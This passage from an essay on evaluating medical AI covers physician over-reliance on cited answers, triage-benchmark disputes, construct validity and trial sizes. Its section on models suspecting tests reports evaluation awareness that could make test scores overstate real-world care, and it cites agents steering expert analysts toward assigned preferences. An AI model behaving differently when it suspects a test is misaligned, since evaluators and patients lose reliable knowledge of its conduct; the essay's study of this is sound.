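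Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answers.

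The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse. This is a much clearer gain than in Kano. However, exam questions are more clear-cut than real patients' cases, and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look without help.

The cases in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong are more worrying. Physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought at least one did. Apparent support helped when CORA was right, since physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time with such support and 34% without it. Physicians used the citations to judge whether to trust the answer. This mostly worked, but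 it failed when a passage dealt with the right disease or drug and did not establish the answer.

These percentages come from small counts: 92% is 23 of 25 decisions, and 34.8% is 8 of 23, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.2 to 52.6%. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its size and cause are uncertain. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally, and physicians who were already unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations.

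### Fewer errors against less resistance

Suppose that becoming more convincing really does make a model harder to resist. Whether patients are worse off then depends on how quickly its errors disappear. Take 100 decisions that a user would have got right alone. If the model is wrong in a share $e$ of them, and the user resists wrong advice in a share $r$ of those cases, the number of harmful reversals is

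$$H = 100\,e\,(1-r)$$

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and users resist 65% of its errors, there are 3.5 harmful reversals per 100 cases. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but users trust it more and resist only 35% of its errors, harmful reversals fall to 0.65 per 100. Even if users stopped checking the better model altogether, there would be only one per 100.

The numbers are invented, except for the two rates of resistance, which are close to the overall and citation-supported rates in the dermatology study. The optimists are right that over-reliance by itself does not cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model, because users can't accept more wrong advice than the model gives. The calculation also leaves out cases in which good advice corrects a user's mistake, which were nearly five times as common as harmful reversals in the dermatology study.

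Suppose the developer measured the 1% error rate on vignettes, and the model is still wrong 10% of the time with real patients. Users who have heard the 1% figure resist only 35% of the errors, so harmful reversals rise to 6.5 per 100 cases, nearly twice as many as with the older model, which nobody fully trusted. A model can therefore do more harm than another with the same error rate if its users overestimate its accuracy. To rule this out, an evaluator has to measure the error rate in the conditions of use.

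The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the better model's few remaining errors were on average more than about 5.4 times as harmful as the old ones, total harm would go up even though reversals went down. Patients are not safer if a dermatologist accepts fewer wrong answers about rosacea but one more about melanoma. There is no particular reason to expect the remaining errors to be worse, but an average error rate doesn't measure how harmful they are.

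### How trust changes with use

The physicians in the dermatology study spent perhaps half an hour with CORA. A clinician who uses a tool every day for a year may come to trust it too much, get tired of its alerts, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Most trials can't distinguish between these effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes over time.

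They separate the effect of a tool into parts. The immediate effect, $\delta$, is the change in outcomes when someone receives its help for the first time. The habituation effect, $\Delta$, is the difference between someone who has had its help all along and someone receiving it for the first time. The total effect is the sum of the two:

$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

If a tool raises accuracy by six points on the first day, but its regular users do eight points worse with it than newcomers, those regular users are two points worse off than if they had never had it. Researchers running a short trial would see only the initial gain and report a success. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference in performance between people whose tool has been taken away and people who never had it. It is positive if the first group learned from the tool and negative if they let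 their own skills decline. To measure all of these effects, they propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and a third group starts or stops using it at staggered dates. Their method formally covers only tools that make a single recommendation and do not change during the trial, which excludes most chatbots, but they argue that the same ideas apply.

Clinicians in Penda's first study may have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool group's first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes before the tool could catch them. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red alert. Taking the tool away from some of them for a month would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

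Wang and Baiocchi point out that a trial can also find no benefit because the tool delivers good advice poorly. For example, AI Consult's effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

### Letting the model decide

If clinicians ignore good advice and accept bad advice, perhaps they shouldn't make the decision. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the leading medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, makes this argument. Its authors include Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla. They reject Wachter's view that doctors with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently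 better, they expect results to be worse if a doctor can overrule it. They think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

Letting a model's output determine treatment directly is a more radical change than improving explanations or workflows. It removes the step where a person decides whether to follow the advice, so none of the advice's benefit can be lost at that step.

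Several comparisons support the idea. Two come from the trials mentioned earlier, in which doctors diagnosed cases first with GPT-4 and later with a collaborative version of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and *From Tool to Teammate* give the model's own scores for those trials. The medical reference service epocrates reports the results of a 2026 study in *Science* that tested o1 on patient management decisions. For the dermatology study, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

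| Score (%) | Doctors without the model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Diagnosis, collaborative GPT | 75 | 82 to 85 | 90 |
| Management, o1 | 34 | 41 (with GPT-4) | 89 |
| Dermatology questions, CORA | 70.8 | 82.6 | about 87.5 |

The model alone scores highest in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. The difference between 90% and the collaborating clinicians' scores was not statistically significant. In the third row, the doctors had GPT-4, an older model than o1, so the comparison can't show that doctors using o1 would have scored lower than o1 alone. The first row is the clearest case, but the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody tested these explanations. In another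 trial, GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on management decisions by 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that they also took about two minutes longer per case.

The essay also relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. As epocrates summarises it, working with the model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. That pattern makes sense if people can't tell who is right when they disagree with the model. Highly expert people are also the most reluctant to take an algorithm's advice.

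If CORA's answer had always been final in the dermatology study, 67 decisions that physicians got wrong would have been right, but 31 in which a physician correctly overruled CORA would have been wrong. That is a net gain of 36 correct decisions, but whether patients would be better off overall depends on what conditions the patients in those 31 cases had.

### What removing the doctor leaves in place

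Doctors' organisations have objected to the essay, though some of their objections don't address its argument. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people presumably would if it saved more lives. The oncologist Vinay Prasad accepts that doctors might make outcomes worse by overriding AI, but complains that both sides are arguing about the future rather than about what to do in the clinic tomorrow.

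Ranji's better reply is that most of the evidence concerns separate tasks and much of it comes from simulated patients. He asks for comparisons that measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm. Peter Brodeur, a lead author on the *Science* study, says in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. The *Science* paper calls for prospective trials. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* does too, even though it accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who have the same AI. It adds that many of the doctors in these studies had never used an advanced chatbot before, so training might narrow the difference.

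The essay's argument also depends on AI being consistently better than the person it replaces. The two African studies provide opposing evidence on this. In Nairobi, the expert panel thought that officers should usually have paid more attention to the red alerts. In Kano, if health workers had followed every suggestion about laboratory tests, more of the changes would have moved their plans away from the physician's plan than towards it. A health service can't tell which situation it is in from a model's general capability, so it has to compare the model's decisions with its staff's on its own patients.

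Clinicians examine patients as well as make decisions. AI Consult read notes that a clinical officer had written after examining the patient. It could tell Njeri to check a baby's heart, but it could not do the examination itself. A clinic that removed the officer would need another source for the notes, and the model's accuracy with the officer's notes would no longer be a reliable guide to its accuracy with the new ones.

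Taking the doctor out still leaves a patient at home to decide whether to follow the model's advice. The student in the cinema has no doctor to overrule the chatbot, but he can still decide to watch the rest of the film. A model can take over completely only where it can carry out the decision itself, for example by issuing a prescription.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and that physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. The state's medical board objected that the system would act without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce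 replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that during the first phase a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

In a Utah pilot program, Doctronic's AI system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases. It passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

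Agreement with a physician is another proxy. It does not show who was right in the remaining 9% of cases, or whether the patients stayed well on the drugs. The agreement rate may also be too high because, as the dermatology study suggests, a physician who sees the system's recommendation before deciding may go along with it even when it is wrong. That agreement then counts as evidence that the system is safe. Utah could avoid this by having physicians decide on a sample of renewals without seeing Doctronic's answer. It would also have to follow the patients to learn whether the renewals are good for them.

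## Whether a model's capability can be known without stating how it was tested

Any figure for a model's capability, such as Doctronic's agreement rate, depends on how it was measured. This weakens the claim that a model has become capable enough to need no evaluation, because someone must first have found out how capable it is.

### A verdict without a test

The claim that a model is capable enough to need no evaluation itself rests on evaluation. A health service that offers a new model for headache advice without testing it must have some reason to think the model will give good advice. If the reason is a high score, the service is relying on a test and its assumptions. If the reason is that the model is newer or larger than the last one, the service is extrapolating from earlier models' test results. Nobody can tell from the numbers inside a language model what it will say to a frightened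 student.

This circularity defeats the claim that no evaluation will be needed at all, but it is a much weaker objection to more modest versions of that claim. People add up a restaurant bill on a pocket calculator without testing it first. Their trust isn't circular, because manufacturers established long ago that calculators work, and arithmetic is the same everywhere. It is coherent to predict that medical models will likewise no longer need testing before each use, but anyone who predicts this needs to say which tests will have shown that the models work, and why the results hold for patients those tests left out.

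### Could long use settle it?

People often learn whether someone is competent without giving them a formal test. A clinic that has worked with a nurse for five years knows whether she gives good telephone advice. A great many people already ask ChatGPT about their health, so perhaps experience could show whether a model is competent too.

A model's capability can be known without stating how it was tested when people see the results of its work. The engineers who built Claude Code could run an edit and see whether it worked, but a chatbot's developer usually never learns what happened to the patient. If a student with a headache closes the chat and takes a painkiller, the log looks the same whether he had a migraine or a haemorrhage.

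Following up the patients would help, but records of outcomes can still mislead if past decisions affected those outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026) study this problem, known as *decision dependency*, in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* Suppose a certain kind of headache ends in disaster for 20% of patients who stay at home and 2% of those who go to hospital, and doctors have always sent nine in ten to hospital. The records will show disaster in just under 4% of cases. A chatbot that used this figure as the risk would rate the headache as fairly harmless and might tell people to stay at home, where the risk is 20%. Zhang and Coston cite child-welfare models with this fault, which rated children as low-risk when their cases had improved because of help.

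Long use can therefore show how capable a model is, but only if someone records the outcomes, decides what to compare them with, and allows for the effect of earlier decisions. This is itself an evaluation, with its own assumptions and with patients as the test subjects.

### Fifty-two per cent of emergencies

The dispute over Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health shows how much a judgment of a model's capability can depend on the test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and the researchers began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported an under-triage rate of 52%, which OpenAI disputed.

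The researchers wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, adding obstacles to getting care, or having a friend or relative play down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). The prompt told it to use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state how confident it was. Three physicians had set the right answers from clinical guidelines, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

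Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single right answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variants, for a total of 64 responses. The chatbot chose C in 33 of them, 28 for asthma and five for ketoacidosis. It therefore under-triaged asthma 88% of the time and ketoacidosis 16% of the time, and the headline rate is an average of the two.

After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot would fail a real user in an emergency, because two or even six illnesses can't represent all the emergencies users have.

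The same reviewer doubted that real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the chatbot answer in its own words. The researchers kept the letter answers, which made the scoring reproducible, and listed the restriction among the study's limitations. They argued that the error rate in real use was probably at least as high, because real users give less complete information. OpenAI's objection that the study was unlike real use implied the opposite. Ramaswamy and colleagues had used only one prompt template, so their data could not show which side was right about other formats.

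### The same vignettes in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied the evaluation format. ChatGPT Health was not available in Sydney, where most of them work, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

Their first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Each model answered under exam-style instructions like those in the original study, and also replied freely to ordinary patient-style messages. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style instructions to 70.1% with the patient-style messages. The researchers then took a single asthma case and changed only the answer format, asking each model 25 times for a letter and 25 times for free text.

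| Emergency care recommended for the asthma case | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

On this case, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have seemed dangerous to a tester who had it answer with letters, but perfect to one who let it write sentences.

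The researchers blamed "evaluation format, not model capability" in the title of the paper's first version, but they softened that claim because of a second study. In it, they ran the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six models in four formats. The first format was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept the original wording but removed the exam instructions and allowed a free reply. For the other two, they rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and asked for either a free reply or a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models, used as judges, converted the free replies into letters.

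| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This reversed the first result. Patient-style messages with free replies had been 6.4 points better than the exam format, and now they were 3.1 points worse. This is partly because the first study changed several things at once and used different cases, including a much more obvious case of ketoacidosis. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues mainly point to the scoring, because someone has to decide which letter a paragraph of advice matches, whereas a letter answer can be scored without interpretation.

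The judges scored every under-triaged free reply on the four emergencies as C. When the ketoacidosis vignette gave only symptoms, the models typically told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis, that they should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that they should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so a judge has to round same-day advice up or down. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, and they often rounded down.

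The size of this effect is clearest where both judges scored the same replies. Of six replies to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, given in its original wording without the exam instructions, one judge counted one as emergency care and the other counted five. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate for the same replies was 46% by the first judge's scores and 25% by the second's. Comparisons between formats are less clear because each format drew a fresh reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

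### How each side can claim the case

Someone who trusts capable models could argue that the test was flawed and made good models look dangerous. The physician who audited a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe, and doubted that an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences needed to go to the emergency department immediately. Telling the models to reason like a frontline clinician brought GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy to 90.0%, though only in a single run.

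But the drop from 52% to 17% doesn't show that the six models are safer than ChatGPT Health. The 52% covers all 16 variants of each vignette. On the plain versions, which were used to test the six models, ChatGPT Health chose too low a letter in one case out of four. The variants also seem to affect some models' answers, and a test of the plain versions would miss that effect. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants for the symptoms-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 responses on asthma and 9 of 16 on ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

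The results also give Ramaswamy and colleagues some support. They had predicted that less tidy messages would not improve performance, and on their scale, patients' wording with free replies did worst of the four formats. Whether this vindicates them depends on whether an answer of "be seen today" counts as a miss.

A defender of explicit assumptions would call the range from 17 to 50% the main result. The facts of the four cases stayed the same though the rate varied, so a rate means little without a description of how the model had to answer. This seems the better argument because it applies equally to favorable scores. The recheck was possible only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their prompts and the chatbot's responses.

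Still, describing the test format did not show how much it affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues had described it in full and listed the requirement to answer with a letter as a limitation, but measuring the effect of that requirement took a new experiment. A BenchmarkCard might not have prompted that experiment, because it has no item for answer format.

One finding from the original study does not depend on letters. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about such thoughts, and the banner appeared in only four. It appeared more often when the patient had no specific method in mind than when they did. The banner is part of the product, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not have tested it on the models they used. The underlying model's scores can't show whether the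 banner works, however capable the model is.

Neither team let the conversation continue, either. In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free replies made the urgency depend on something the patient had not yet reported, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted answers to the model's questions the most important missing experiment. Hua and colleagues took a small step towards it in July by running four scripted cases.

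### What a medical score measures

Researchers can't measure a language model's medical knowledge directly, so they infer it from answers to questions, much as psychologists infer depression from a questionnaire. A test's *construct validity*, a term that Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955, is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should check medical benchmarks the way psychologists check their tests. Its example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists have tested whether its scores predict clinical diagnoses and compared its questions with the official criteria for depression. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine criteria, partly covered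 two and omitted agitation. Another check is whether differences in people's scores reflect differences in their depression rather than in some unrelated trait.

Alaa and colleagues tried similar checks on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. They matched each question to ten notes from a large academic medical centre. In each note, the doctor's assessment and plan included the drug or diagnosis that was the right answer to the question. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the real cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. Across the seven models in their results, the two accuracies are practically uncorrelated (the coefficient works out at about −0.06). Each model was only 1 to 14 percentage points more accurate on patients matched to questions it had answered correctly than on all the patients.

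Seven models are too few to rule out a connection, and all are now old. Format complicates this comparison too, because the exam questions were multiple-choice and the questions on the hospital notes were not. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the notes, so its 28% may partly reflect a tendency not to answer. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it does show that a hospital can run this kind of check.

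Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals routinely test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the building. A leaderboard would then rank the benchmarks, and developers could choose the ones endorsed by hospitals like those they hope to supply. Alaa and colleagues argue against replacing benchmarks with studies of how models affect care, saying that few researchers can put a model into a working health system, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark.

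If a hospital had shown that a benchmark predicts accuracy on its own patients, it would have much better reason to trust the next model's score. That would support the view that ordinary benchmarks suffice, but the hospital would have had to test the benchmark's assumptions first, as Raman and colleagues ask. Hospital notes are also an imperfect standard, because clinicians rather than patients write them, and because they record what the doctor decided, which may have been wrong.

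The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), whose authors include Bean and Mahdi from the Oxford trial, reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported claims, and offers benchmark designers a checklist.

### Could a model find the assumptions itself?

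Future models may work out the assumptions themselves, so that nobody needs to write them down. A health service could give a model the benchmark, the score and a description of the clinic, and ask what might go wrong. Zhang and Coston tested a related skill by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from past records, in settings where decision dependency makes the obvious method wrong.

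In the healthcare setting, a health system wants to offer extra support to the patients who will need the most care without it, using cost as a proxy for need. Some patients in the records have already had the support, which may have changed their costs. Let $X$ be what the records contain about a patient beforehand, $Y$ the later cost, and $T$ whether the patient had the support (1 for yes, 0 for no). Write $Y(0)$ for the cost the patient would have had without it. A model trained on all the records estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average recorded cost of similar patients, but the health system needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$. The simplest remedy is to train only on patients who had no support:

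$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T = 0]$$

This works only if, among patients with the same $X$, those who received support would have cost about the same without it as those who didn't receive it. It fails if doctors chose the sickest patients for reasons not in the records. The model also needs data from some similar patients who went without support.

The other two settings had the same structure. In child welfare, the code had to predict the risk of another report about a child if hotline staff did not open an investigation. In employment, it had to predict what a person would earn without a training programme.

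Zhang and Coston sent each model seven versions of the request, each 30 times per dataset, and collected 9,240 responses. The six older models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the five newer ones included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The most basic version of the request described the task and the data without stating exactly what to predict. Another added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. A language model scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

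| Code with a suitable method (%) | Older models, bare request | Newer models, bare request | Older models, with context | Newer models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 | 23 | 51 | 100 |
| Healthcare | 0 | 2 | 57 | 99 |
| Employment | 20 | 78 | 51 | 99 |

The newer models' progress supports the optimists. These models needed only a few plain sentences about the setting to find the right method, and their responses often disclosed when they hadn't used it. With the bare request in child welfare, 57% of their responses mentioned the problem without fixing it, but most of these (63 of 86) included a warning that the code did not predict what the risk would be without an intervention. The high figure for employment is weaker evidence because the data come from a famous study, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models may have seen the solution in training.

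The healthcare row is harder to reconcile with the optimists' view. The newer models went from 2% to 99% when the request explained, in ordinary words, what the programme did and how staff would use the prediction. Those are facts about the health system that a model can't reliably infer from a list of columns and ten example rows, so someone had to supply them. A good statistician would probably have asked for them, and a future model might too, but the study scored only one response to each request.

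Responses that used the right method also rarely included the assumptions behind it. When models were instructed to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the older models named an underlying assumption in 2% of the responses with suitable code, and the newer ones in 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, which suggests that models can do this regularly.

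Human reviewers may not notice what a model leaves out. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents a preference about choices such as which outcome to measure. Expert analysts working with the agents went along with these preferences in 86% of the choices. If a model chose a poor proxy for health, an expert reviewing its work might well accept it.

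The claim that models can find hidden assumptions is circular in the same way as the claim that they are capable. In healthcare, the newer models find these assumptions almost never or almost always, depending on a few sentences in the request.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that newer models more often suspect they are being tested, which makes that assumption less safe. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behaviour. Those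 audits concerned conduct, not medical advice, but a prompt that demands a letter and a confidence score is easy to recognise as a test. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test score will overstate how careful it will be with the student.

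## How much testing very good models would need

Even if a model behaved the same way in tests as in use, a health service would have to decide how many cases to test before trusting it. The service would need fewer cases to show that a more capable model helps people, but more to show that disasters are as rare as the developer hopes.

### Large benefits are cheap to show

In a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

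$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two groups' failure rates and $d$ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the usual conventions for false alarms and missed effects. Luck alone makes the measured difference vary, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, and under those conventions the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting $d$ equal to that and solving for $n$ gives a factor of $2 \times 2.8^2$, or about 16.

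| Failure rate without the model | Failure rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 21 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 75,000 |

The two groups in the last row total 150,000 people, close to the 139,000 that the Kenyan trial's senior author thought would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

A model that helps a great deal needs only a small trial. In the Oxford trial, people chose the wrong disposition more than half the time, with or without a chatbot. If a new model cut wrong choices from 55% to 5%, about 14 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would want more people to cover a range of illnesses, but far fewer than the 600 responses per group in the original. This weakens Wachter's complaint about the harm of waiting, because delay does the most harm when the benefit is large, which is also when a trial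 can be smallest.

A better model can shrink the trial only so far, because it can't prevent more failures than would occur without it. If the failure rate without the model is $r$ and a perfect model brings it down to zero, the formula still gives about $8/r$ people in each group when $r$ is small. That is 400 people per group for an outcome that affects 2% of patients, and 8,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000.

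### Why drug trials are slow

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes a similar argument about drugs. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that bureaucracy delays clinical trials, but he attributes much, though far from all, of their slowness to the need to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worthwhile. Drugs that work very well are approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

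Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test drugs for it on a rat model that predicts human responses unusually well, and 83.7% of its late-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are infrequent even in people at high risk, so researchers have to wait for enough to happen.

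The formula supports both Amodei's point that a larger $d$ shrinks a trial and Teslo's point that rare outcomes keep it large. Teslo is also right about follow-up time, which the formula leaves out. A trial of headache advice should need less follow-up than a trial of an osteoporosis drug, because a missed haemorrhage usually becomes obvious much sooner than a weak bone. But it would still need many participants, because most people with a headache have nothing dangerous.

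Amodei's argument also doesn't justify skipping evaluation of AI models themselves. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) repeats that drugs with larger effects can have smaller and cheaper trials, but distinguishes the technologies that AI will speed up from AI itself. He wants third-party testing to be mandatory for the most powerful models, with a qualified tester, and wants the government to have the power to block a release. The tests would cover four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bad medical advice is not one of them, so neither part of the proposal clearly applies to a medical chatbot.

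### Parachutes

Some doctors go further and argue that an effect can be too large to need a randomised trial. The famous example is the parachute, from Smith and Pell's *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), a spoof systematic review in the *BMJ*. Smith and Pell searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and that people who jump without parachutes may differ from those who jump with them, for example in their mental health. They then invited the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine to take part in a placebo-controlled trial of parachutes.

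The joke raises the serious problem of how to recognise a treatment that, like a parachute, needs no randomised trial. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, suggest a rule of thumb. The difference between treated and untreated patients should have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and the rate of improvement with treatment should be more than ten times the rate without it. Other differences between the two groups can easily double an apparent effect but very rarely multiply it by ten.

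One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck up one nostril. The mother blocks the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead pops out. If it had been stuck for two hours, there were 720 ten-second periods in which it didn't move, followed by one in which it did. Counting half a success in the untreated time, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of

$$\frac{1/1}{0.5/720} = 1440$$

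A single success could be luck that somebody chose to report, so Glasziou and colleagues also looked for a series of cases. The technique had worked for 15 of 19 children, which they considered enough to recommend it without a trial. By contrast, hormone replacement therapy seemed to protect women's hearts in observational studies, but the apparent effect was only about twofold, and randomised trials later found that the therapy increased the risk of heart disease.

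Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) state the condition more simply in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*. A control group adds nothing if everyone already knows what would happen to it, for example that nearly all the patients would soon die. Their listed affiliations include ZOLL, which makes defibrillators, but the point is sound, and Glasziou and colleagues also list defibrillation among treatments with dramatic effects.

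The usual reply is that very few treatments are like parachutes, and that doctors are bad at telling which ones are. By early 2016, medical articles had likened 35 practices to a parachute. Researchers had completed, started or planned a randomised trial for 22 of them. Trials had clearly shown a benefit for only six and refuted the claimed benefit of five others. Doctors have also been wrong about more ordinary treatments. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* counts 396 reversals, in which a trial contradicted an established practice.

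### Could medical AI be a parachute?

Some uses of AI might qualify. Suppose a woman has been ill for ten years without a diagnosis, a model suggests a rare genetic disease, and a blood test confirms it within a month. By the same arithmetic as for the bead, the rate of diagnosis is 240 times what it was in the previous 120 months. If this happened to most of the patients in a consecutive series, nobody would need a control group to conclude that the model finds missed diagnoses. The series would have to include everyone who tried the model, because newspapers are less likely to hear from people it sent for useless tests. A model that translates discharge instructions for patients who can't read them at all might also qualify.

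Even in these cases, the obvious effect may be only the first step towards the outcome that matters. Glasziou and colleagues point out that a hearing aid affects hearing immediately, but that reliably detecting its effect on quality of life takes a randomised trial. Similarly, a diagnosis might be undeniably correct without clearly improving the patient's life, particularly if the disease has no treatment.

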